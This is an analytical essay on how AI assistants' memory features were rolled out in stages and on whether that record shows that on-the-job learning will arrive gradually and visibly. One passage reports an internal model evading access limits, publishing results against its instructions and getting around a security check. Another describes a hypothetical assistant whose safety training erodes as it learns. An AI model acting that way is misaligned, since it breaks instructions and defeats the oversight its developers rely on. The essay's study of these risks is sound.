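The releases have been most cautious for business and regulated workspaces. OpenAI has let owners of Enterprise accounts turn memory off for everyone since the feature was first released. Dots were off by default for Enterprise customers, and Computer History requires an administrator to grant access before an employee can opt in.

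This exception is getting weaker, though. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, in July 2026, it kept the web and mobile versions off for Enterprise and Edu customers for only two weeks. After that they turned on automatically unless an administrator had opted out, so a feature that is "off by default" may not stay off if the administrator does nothing. Anthropic turned memory on for members of most new organizations at the end of October.

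Only Microsoft's Recall clearly moved in the other direction, from on by default to opt-in, in response to a public outcry before its release.

### Cost and revenue

OpenAI was unusually direct about why free users had to wait for dreaming. In June 2026 it wrote that it had cut the computing needed to serve dreaming to them by a factor of about five, which made it possible to begin offering it. Dreaming takes more computing than keeping a list of notes because it runs in the background, reading through a person's chats and rewriting their profile even if they never ask a question that needs it.

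OpenAI hasn't published what dreaming costs, but hypothetical figures show why a fivefold cut matters. At ten cents per user per month, dreaming would cost $50 million a month for 500 million users, most of whom pay nothing. After the cut, it would cost $10 million.

Even here, cost wasn't the only reason, since OpenAI also mentioned its "quality bar". A cheap version may have existed for months but worked badly. OpenAI also used some of the saving to give Plus and Pro users more memory.

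Free users got saved memories more than four months after Plus subscribers. Cost is a poor explanation for the delay, because the model only wrote a short line during an existing chat and read a short list at the start of the next one. OpenAI said it ran the initial test to learn how useful memory was.

Revenue is the obvious alternative explanation for the staging. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell subscriptions and released their main memory features to paying customers first. Meta makes its money from advertising and earns more when it knows more about each user, so it has little reason to keep memory from people who don't subscribe. It didn't announce a paid stage.

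Cost and revenue are hard to separate as reasons for staging a release, because either would lead a company to give a feature to subscribers first. The difference is in when free users get it. If cost is the obstacle, the feature should reach them soon after it gets cheaper to provide. If the company is using the feature to sell subscriptions, it can hold it back for longer, until a rival gives it away or there is something newer to sell.

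Cost seems to explain the limits on ChatGPT's scheduled tasks for free users. Since August 2026, free users can have three active tasks, which run at most once a day and in flexible time windows, while subscribers can have tasks that run every hour. Flexible windows would let OpenAI run the free tasks when its computers are less busy, and OpenAI would have little reason to design them purely to push people to subscribe.

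The finance feature is more ambiguous. OpenAI gave it to Pro users in May 2026, to Plus users in June and to free users in October, 140 days after the start. But when OpenAI opened its Health feature more widely in July, it made adults in the United States on every consumer plan eligible at once. Both features use sensitive records that users must choose to connect. OpenAI hasn't stated a rule that explains why the finance feature went to the most expensive plan first and the Health feature didn't.

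### What kept Europe waiting

In April 2025 OpenAI said that European regions required additional external reviews before it could release chat-history memory there. Its announcement didn't name the rules, but the list of excluded countries suggests data protection law. OpenAI left out the European Union, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the European Economic Area, Britain kept a close copy after leaving the EU, and Switzerland has a similar law. The EU's AI Act can't account for the whole list because it doesn't apply in Britain or Switzerland.

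The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for processing personal data. It sets stricter conditions for data about health, religion and some other subjects. Before processing data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, a company must assess that risk, and if it can't reduce the risk enough, it must consult the regulator. That consultation would count as an external review. OpenAI may have meant this kind of consultation or a less formal conversation with regulators.

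The review, whatever it was, didn't take long. OpenAI began the European release on 8 May, and LatestLY's *OpenAI's Rollout of ChatGPT Memory Improvements to Plus and Pro Users* reproduces a company post from the next day announcing that the release was complete. Subscribers in Europe had waited 29 days. In June, OpenAI released the lighter version for free users in Europe at the same time as elsewhere.

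Other OpenAI features had similarly short delays. The file library, one of the sources ChatGPT can now draw on, reached the European Economic Area within 52 days, and Computer History took a week. A week is enough time for paperwork or a final check, but probably not for resolving a serious obstacle in European law.

Google's delays have been much longer, and its reasons are less clear. They affect both Personal Intelligence and Gemini Spark, an agent that can use a person's logged-in accounts to arrange a viewing or begin a flight booking. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google expanded Spark to more than 160 countries in July but left out Europe and Nigeria, without giving a reason. European subscribers therefore paid for the same plans without the feature Google was promoting most. On 3 December Google extended the same kind of help, now called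 Gemini Tasks and open to free users, from six countries to 184 more markets. It was still unavailable in Europe, and a Google representative said the team was working on it (Simons, 2026, *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*).

Punto Informatico inferred that the GDPR had delayed Personal Intelligence, but a different law might be involved. The Digital Markets Act is an EU competition law for the largest technology companies. Under it, the EU has demanded that Apple give rival assistants the same access to its system, and Constantin notes that Apple blamed this for the delay to its new version of Siri. Google faces similar demands for Android. But like the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act doesn't apply in Britain or Switzerland, so it doesn't explain the delay there, and neither it nor the GDPR explains the delay in Nigeria.

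European law probably doesn't ban such products in general, since OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which can use connected apps and finish long tasks, in all supported regions in July. In September it withheld dots from Pro users in Europe. The two products have a lot in common, but a dot also reads a person's apps when nobody has given it a task. That difference may matter legally, or OpenAI may have wanted fewer users at first.

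"European law" is thus a fair short explanation for the 29 days in 2025, when the company said so itself. For most later cases it is a guess, and it suits companies that would rather not give another reason.

### Competition and the import tools

Competition mostly explains why companies stopped holding features back. The clearest example is Anthropic, which made Claude's memory free in March 2026, during a surge of new users. Bloomberg pointed out that free ChatGPT users already had memory.

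Anthropic also made it easier for users to copy and paste their history from ChatGPT and other assistants into Claude. Google followed with an import tool on 26 March. As Gaertner describes Google's presentation of the tool, the user copies a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, which writes out what it remembers about them. They then paste the result into Gemini and click "Add memory". In Google's mock-up, the pasted text was titled "User Onboarding Memory Log" and included a description of it as "a durable synthesis" of the person's stored memories.

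Memory makes it harder to switch assistants, and these tools address that problem. The longer someone uses ChatGPT, the more it has stored about them, and the more tedious it is to start again somewhere else. That helps the company with the most users, which was OpenAI, so its rivals had a strong reason to make the stored information portable.

Importing also makes personalization much less gradual for the user. Suppose the vegetarian has used ChatGPT for two years and switches to Gemini. Gemini can have details of her diet, work and travels the same day. It also gets ChatGPT's mistakes, and a wrong inference may look more reliable in a tidy summary than it did in the original chat. She can read the text before pasting it, a check most users don't get with a profile.

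That spring, in the four weeks up to the launch of Google's import tool, free users got Gemini's chat memory, Claude's memory and, in the United States, Personal Intelligence. The timing shows how quickly differences between free products can disappear when companies compete for the same people. It doesn't prove that Google was responding to Anthropic, because Google may have planned all of its releases months earlier.

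### Caution

Anthropic came closest to delaying memory to test its safety. Individual subscribers got Claude's memory 42 days after the first workplaces did, following the further testing Anthropic had promised.

OpenAI acknowledged in February 2024 that memory raised new privacy and safety questions, and said it was working to assess and reduce biases, but it didn't give these concerns as the reason for starting with a small group. Microsoft delayed Recall over security, but only after outsiders had shown its flaws. Google has cited privacy as a reason to make Personal Intelligence opt-in, but that doesn't explain the order in which countries and plans got it.

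If safety had been the main reason for the long waits for memory, the companies would probably have mentioned it more often. They have cited safety when holding back models, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it paused some training. Still, they may do more safety testing than they announce, and a limited first release is sensible even if nobody explains it.

### What happens when the cause is absent

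The reason for a delay matters because it determines whether the next feature will also be delayed. Suppose an assistant could learn on the job, so that three months of planning lunches made it a better planner, and its developer could provide this at almost no cost. The developer would then have no cost reason to start with subscribers, and cost is the best-documented reason for any of the delays.

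Data protection law might not delay the release of agents that learn skills from experience either. It applied to memory because memory consists of facts about people, but an agent may need no personal data to learn from its own mistakes how to reconcile two spreadsheets. The law may well not cover that kind of improvement, and a company could then release it in Paris and Chicago on the same day unless some other law prevented it.

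Companies would still have a revenue reason to favour subscribers, at least for a while, but anyone with $20 could subscribe. Competition would push them to release faster, particularly if a rival had just announced the same thing. Of the causes considered here, only caution depends on how dangerous an ability is, and the memory releases offer less evidence of caution than of the other causes.

A company also has to use a delay to test and improve the feature. OpenAI's 2024 test led it to add the "Memory updated" notice before it released the feature to free users generally, and Anthropic says it made adjustments during its 42-day delay. A company waiting for computing to get cheaper may learn nothing about safety, however long it waits.

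## Does this record show that learning abilities arrive gradually and visibly?

The history of memory can sound reassuring about AI that learns skills, even though such AI might face few of the delays that memory did. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Between 2024 and 2026, companies gave assistants memory in stages. They announced most of the stages and let most users turn memory off.
2. Memory is an early form of learning from experience.
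3. Later forms of learning will arrive the way the early ones did.
4. So on-the-job learning will also arrive in stages, with announcements and an off switch.
5. So people will have time to notice its dangers and respond before they become serious.

Step 1 is mostly true, and step 2 is true if "learning" is used loosely. The record doesn't establish step 3, and more memory releases wouldn't either, however carefully companies stage them, because step 3 depends on whether memory is a good guide to other learning abilities.

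### Five claims in one

"Gradual and visible" combines several claims. Suppose a company builds a bookkeeping agent that gets better at bookkeeping the longer it works.

| Claim | For the bookkeeping agent | For memory |
|---|---|---|
| Access is gradual | Some customers get it before others | True, though $20 a month often removed the wait |
| Ability grows gradually | Each version learns a little better than the last | Partly true; OpenAI described one improvement as a sudden jump |
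| Users can see it | The owner can find out what the agent has learned | Partly true; ChatGPT's summary leaves things out |
| Outsiders can see it | Researchers and governments can tell how well it learns | Often late; OpenAI's first scores for dreaming came after fourteen months |
| People can reverse it | Somebody can remove a bad lesson | Mostly true, with some work |

Any of these can be true without the others. The company could offer a finished learning agent to 1 percent of its customers, then 10 percent, then everyone, so access would grow slowly while the ability stayed the same. Or the ability could improve for two years inside the company and then reach the public all at once. The agent could also show each owner a list of what it had learned while nobody outside the company knew how fast it was improving.

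Step 5 depends mainly on how fast the ability grows and how soon outsiders find out about it. The record of memory releases provides stronger evidence about access than about either of these.

### The case for gradual arrival

The best argument for step 3 is that the pressures that led companies to release memory early also apply to learning. Patel (2025) argues in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that AI companies have an incentive to release any innovation quickly. He therefore expects the public to get plenty of warning, because it will see "a broken early version of continual learning" long before a system that learns like a person.

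In December 2025 Patel compared continual learning to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context window. GPT-3 showed that in-context learning could be powerful, but researchers are still improving it years later. Patel predicted that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Companies do say that agents learn when they keep notes, so whether the first prediction came true depends on whether stored notes count as continual learning.

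Early versions also tend to fail visibly. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that the model Kimi K2.5 treats notes at the start of its context window as important even when they are irrelevant. It always brings up a note about an apple, while Claude ignores the note. The post predicts that better notes and better use of long context will together produce a useful kind of continual learning over 2026 and 2027. If so, developers can fix this fault before agents that share it are given important work such as running payroll.

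Companies also have commercial reasons to announce that an agent improves with practice, because customers won't pay extra for an ability they don't know about. OpenAI advertised longer memory to sell a subscription, and it would presumably advertise learning too.

OpenAI has based a policy on this expectation. In March 2025, its *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, as arriving in a single moment, which was why it at first withheld its early model GPT-2. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

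Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His criticism is a good reason not to treat the policy as evidence for the forecast behind it, that progress is continuous. If a company releases products in small steps because it expects continuous progress, those steps don't show that it is right.

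OpenAI also wrote that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. This caveat applies to memory because on-the-job learning could well depend on a different training method.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change for a different reason. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes new AI methods from the products built with them and from people's adoption of those products. They expect the economic effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

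Narayanan and Kapoor's example of learning from experience is the self-driving car. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the cars. This took more than two decades, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, needed a few hours. AlphaZero could lose games harmlessly, but a car crash can kill someone, so the car companies had to expand slowly from one round of learning to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor think agents that book travel or answer customers face a milder version of the same limit. They add that much of the knowledge in an organization is unwritten, and that many organizations won't want to share their data with an AI company.

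They also doubt that one breakthrough algorithm will make learning efficient in every setting. But they write that "sudden improvements in AI methods are certainly possible", so their essay supports the claim that effects will be slow more strongly than the claim that the ability will arrive slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warn against "the false comfort of prediction". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* states explicitly that their argument about jobs is the one based on slow adoption. Their argument about safety relies on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. Citing them for step 5 therefore applies their argument about jobs to a question about safety.

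### Does learning through notes count?

Memory does not change a model's weights. If on-the-job learning requires changing them, it may be a different kind of ability, and the memory releases would be weak evidence of how it will arrive.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the difference with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights update as people use it. CodeBot sometimes refuses a request, and the user objects, often truthfully, that they are a security professional. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies people, it learns that objections usually come from legitimate users, and it refuses less and less over thousands of conversations. This happens without an attack and leaves no note for a reviewer to find. New learning could also overwrite CodeBot's safety training, because the same weights hold both.

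Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that notes can't produce real understanding. In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines a model that was trained on data containing no linear algebra and is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that build on the books.

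Byrnes's reason is that the concepts depend on each other. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication. People's brains change as they read, so chapter five is easier after chapter four. A model with frozen weights has to work through the whole chain of concepts again for each new token, in a fixed number of processing steps. Byrnes thinks any notes it writes for itself will be as unintelligible to it as the textbook was.

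Another participant replied that a model can write an explanation, read it back and build on it, so it doesn't have to understand everything in one pass. Training could reward models for writing explanations that they can use later. He agreed that current models are bad at this. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment.

The dispute may not matter much for most jobs, because much of what workers learn is routine, such as a bookkeeper learning that one supplier always sends its invoices twice. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback on deployed work while their weights stay frozen. On 23 of its tasks, Mistral Large appears to have succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts on its own and in 22 with a store to draw on. Claude Sonnet 5's successes rose from 13 to 19. Both models still failed most of the time, but if gains like these hold up in real jobs, some on-the-job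 learning will be in the same class as memory.

Other researchers are making the weights easier to update. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that improves an agent from its experience in deployment by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. For a block of original weights W, the adapter adds the product of two much thinner blocks, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter whose B and A are 16 numbers wide contains 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. The developer can also remove the adapter and recover W exactly, so learning through weights can be reversible.

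The developer has to remove everything in the adapter at once, though, because training spreads each lesson over the same numbers. A single lesson can't be deleted like a line in a list of notes. *CLaaS* also puts the learning behind an ordinary chat interface, so without an added display, a user would see only that the answers had changed.

Companies may well combine the two kinds of learning. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares them and finds that agents with retained experience spend less time repeating exploration, but may skip checks that the current task needs. The baker's agent might see the same flour price for ten weeks, stop opening the supplier's price list, and quote a customer the wrong amount when the price changes in week eleven. The paper suggests further training to improve how agents use their experience. A company could release an agent that learns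 through notes and later change its weights so that it uses those notes better, perhaps in what looks to customers like a routine update.

The release of memory features is therefore fair evidence about how learning through notes will arrive, but much weaker evidence about learning through weights, because lessons stored in weights are harder to see and remove.

### What a staged release can catch

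Releasing a feature to subscribers before free users doesn't make the feature any weaker. The best argument for a staged release is that the first users find faults while few people have the feature. OpenAI's 2024 test of saved memories worked this way.

It works best for common faults. Suppose a fault will harm one user in 100,000, and a company first tries the feature on 10,000 people. The chance that none of them encounters it is:

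(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

So nine times out of ten, the test finds nothing. If the company then releases the feature to 100 million people, about 1,000 of them will be harmed. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 would almost certainly have turned up in the test.

An agent that learns can also develop faults slowly. If it starts skipping checks only after three months of experience, a two-week test will miss this no matter how many people take part. Even the 42 days between the release of Claude's memory to workplaces and its release to individuals would have been too short. A company could test for longer, but only by holding back a product that seemed to be working.

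### Use inside the company before release

A company's own staff may have a new ability before staged access begins. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how this early use can go wrong.

About two months before that post of 20 July, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a mathematical conjecture by Paul Erdős. The company had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods, and a limited group was using it under monitoring. The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way around limits on outside access, then posted its results on a public site, despite instructions to share them only internally. OpenAI quickly took the results down,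 but other people had already seen the method and later used it. In another case the model deliberately got around an automated security check.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that checks a whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI rated what they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access.

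The new ability here was persistence, not on-the-job learning, but the order of events matters for any new ability. OpenAI's staff had received the model, lost it, and been using it again for several weeks before OpenAI published its account of the failures. Even ChatGPT's unexplained memory upgrade of April 2025 was more visible, because subscribers could try it.

OpenAI draws the opposite lesson. It says the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment, because a small, monitored release revealed problems that the tests had missed, before more people had access. This is reasonable, and the public also knew that the model existed and OpenAI described the failures in detail. But outsiders depended on OpenAI to disclose those failures, and it chose when to do so.

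In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. These risks can arise before release, so a feature's launch date doesn't show when they begin.

A company might also keep an AI that learns well to itself for longer than it did with memory features. Patel's argument for early release relies on the assumption that selling an innovation is the best use of it. A list of users' food preferences is worth little until it is in a product, but an agent that kept getting better at AI research could be worth more to the company used internally than sold. Competition would still push the company to sell it eventually, or to sell a weaker version.

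Meanwhile, outsiders would have to rely on hints. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. These statements give some warning, but they are hard to assess without published tests.

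### One update for every copy

Copies of an AI model could merge what they learn into one set of weights, whereas a bookkeeper who learns a better method has to teach it to the others. In his June 2025 essay, Patel concluded that a single AI might in effect learn every job in the world at once. He expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" when continual learning was solved, and thought such an AI might quickly become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms.

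Even before any merging, a thousand agents that each work for one day have 1,000 working days of experience in total, or about four years at 250 days a year. A million agents would have 4,000 years. But much of that experience would be the same, as Patel was emphasizing by December. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal, while the millionth is unlikely to see something important that all the others missed.

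He suggested that the gains might follow a power law, in which multiplying the number of agents multiplies the benefit by a smaller factor. If the exponent were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, a thousand times as many agents would learn about eight times as much. He also expected rivals to copy the first company's method soon, which would keep that company from getting far ahead. Copying would do less to slow the pace of change for everyone else, since several companies would then have the ability.

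Merging the lessons is hard in practice. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that the company training a model usually can't access the places where customers use it. Real work also tends to produce written feedback, such as an error message, but standard training methods need a score. The paper proposes extracting lessons from records of the agent's work, training them into the model, redeploying it, and repeating this with the improved model's records.

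Each redeployment would give the developer a natural point to test the model, but a mistake could also reach every user then. The company could withdraw a bad update centrally, as OpenAI did with the overly agreeable GPT-4o, but it couldn't undo what people or agents had already done with the model.

*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argues that agents should keep learning after deployment because the world keeps changing, and that training an agent and then fixing it in place only delays the problem. If companies did this with general assistants, the weights would change gradually, without pauses between updates, and testers would have no obvious version to test.

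### A method that skips the products

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models like those behind today's assistants will never become the most dangerous kind of AI, and that somebody will eventually discover a different method, closer to how the human brain learns. He expects that for years this method will do nothing that language models can't do better, so few people will pay attention to it. Once it becomes clearly relevant, he thinks reaching superintelligence will take only zero to 30 person-years of further research, which could mean anywhere from almost no time to two years.

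He expects companies probably won't release this kind of AI in stages, because there will be no good moment to release it. It will need so little computing power that its developers won't depend on customers to pay for it. An engineer who could spend a month preparing a weak version for sale would do better to spend the month improving it. Tests would also be unreliable, because the AI might fail to understand something when the developers test it on Monday and work it out by Friday.

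Byrnes considers the objection that such a profitable method would already have been found. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but gives wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction as examples. His main evidence is the brain, which shows that an algorithm for learning almost anything exists, but not that the last part of the search for one will be short.

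His reason is that smooth progress needs something to slow it down, and he can't see what that would be. But bottlenecks are often easier to see afterwards. Patel points out that training models on maths and coding problems with checkable answers looks simple in hindsight, yet by his count it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first model trained this way. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI research to climbing a mountain and repeatedly finding that what looked like the summit wasn't.

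Byrnes's forecast is hard to test against the record of memory releases because it is consistent with that record. He expected companies to keep selling assistants based on language models, and improving them in small steps, while researchers worked on the new method in obscurity. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a later conversation, began with the interviewer's surprise at how capable and friendly Claude Code had become, but still described the next generation of AI as qualitatively different.

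### How much the record should change anyone's mind

One way to weigh this evidence is Bayes' rule, which multiplies a person's odds before seeing the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose someone thinks on-the-job learning is equally likely to arrive gradually or suddenly. If it is going to arrive gradually, she thinks there was a 90 percent chance of seeing memory released roughly as it was. If it is going to arrive suddenly, she puts the chance at 70 percent. That is still high, because companies had ordinary reasons, such as cost and subscriptions, to stage memory in any case. Her new odds in favour of gradual arrival are:

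(0.5 / 0.5) × (0.9 / 0.7) ≈ 1.29

This is a probability of 1.29 / 2.29, or about 56 percent, so the whole history of memory features has raised her belief by six percentage points. Someone who started at 20 percent would end at about 24 percent.

The 70 percent is the number to argue about.

| Chance of this record if learning arrives suddenly | Belief in gradual arrival, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
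| 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 45% | 67% |
| 30% | 75% |

Byrnes's view belongs near the top of the table. To justify the bottom row, someone would have to explain why companies would usually have released memory differently if they were going to develop on-the-job learning suddenly. That is hard to explain because a list of notes may have little in common with a new way of training weights.

The seven main features in the comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok weren't released independently, so they shouldn't all count as new evidence. Applying the same ratio seven times would raise the person's belief from 50 to 85 percent, which is too high because the seventh release added very little to the first six.

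She should also do the calculation separately for each of the five claims. After reading the record, she could reasonably be more confident that access will be gradual, while her view of internal use stays the same or becomes more pessimistic.

### What would be stronger evidence

The most useful observation would be of a product that gets better at its work with experience and is first released in a weak form. For each version, the developer could compare an experienced copy with a fresh one and publish the results. Suppose a series of small gains over two years were 60 percent likely if learning abilities arrive gradually and 20 percent likely if they arrive suddenly. Seeing those gains would triple the odds of gradual arrival and raise the person's belief in it from 56 to about 79 percent.

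A single update that made agents much better learners in a dozen unrelated jobs would be evidence against gradual arrival. If such an update were 5 percent likely under gradual arrival and 30 percent likely under sudden arrival, her belief in gradual arrival would fall from 56 to about 18 percent. Offering the update to subscribers first wouldn't change this much.

Visibility to outsiders is best measured by the delay between a company's first internal use of a learning system and its first public account of how well the system learns. Companies could publish both dates. Short delays would support step 5 even if the ability improved quickly. If an outside audit found that a company had been updating a popular assistant's weights from users' work without announcing it, that would be strong evidence against step 4.

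Showing that learning can be reversed would require a test on a system that learns through its weights, because deleting a saved memory doesn't show that changes to weights can be undone. A company could teach an agent something false but harmless, let it learn from other work for a few months, and then try to remove the false lesson without damaging the rest of what it learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model learns in deployment and evaluating it again whenever it drifts too far from the version that was tested.

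Evidence against Byrnes would be harder to find, because he expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous. Several more years of orderly product releases would fit his forecast. A better test would be whether language models can do what he says they can't, such as learning linear algebra from textbooks after being trained without it.
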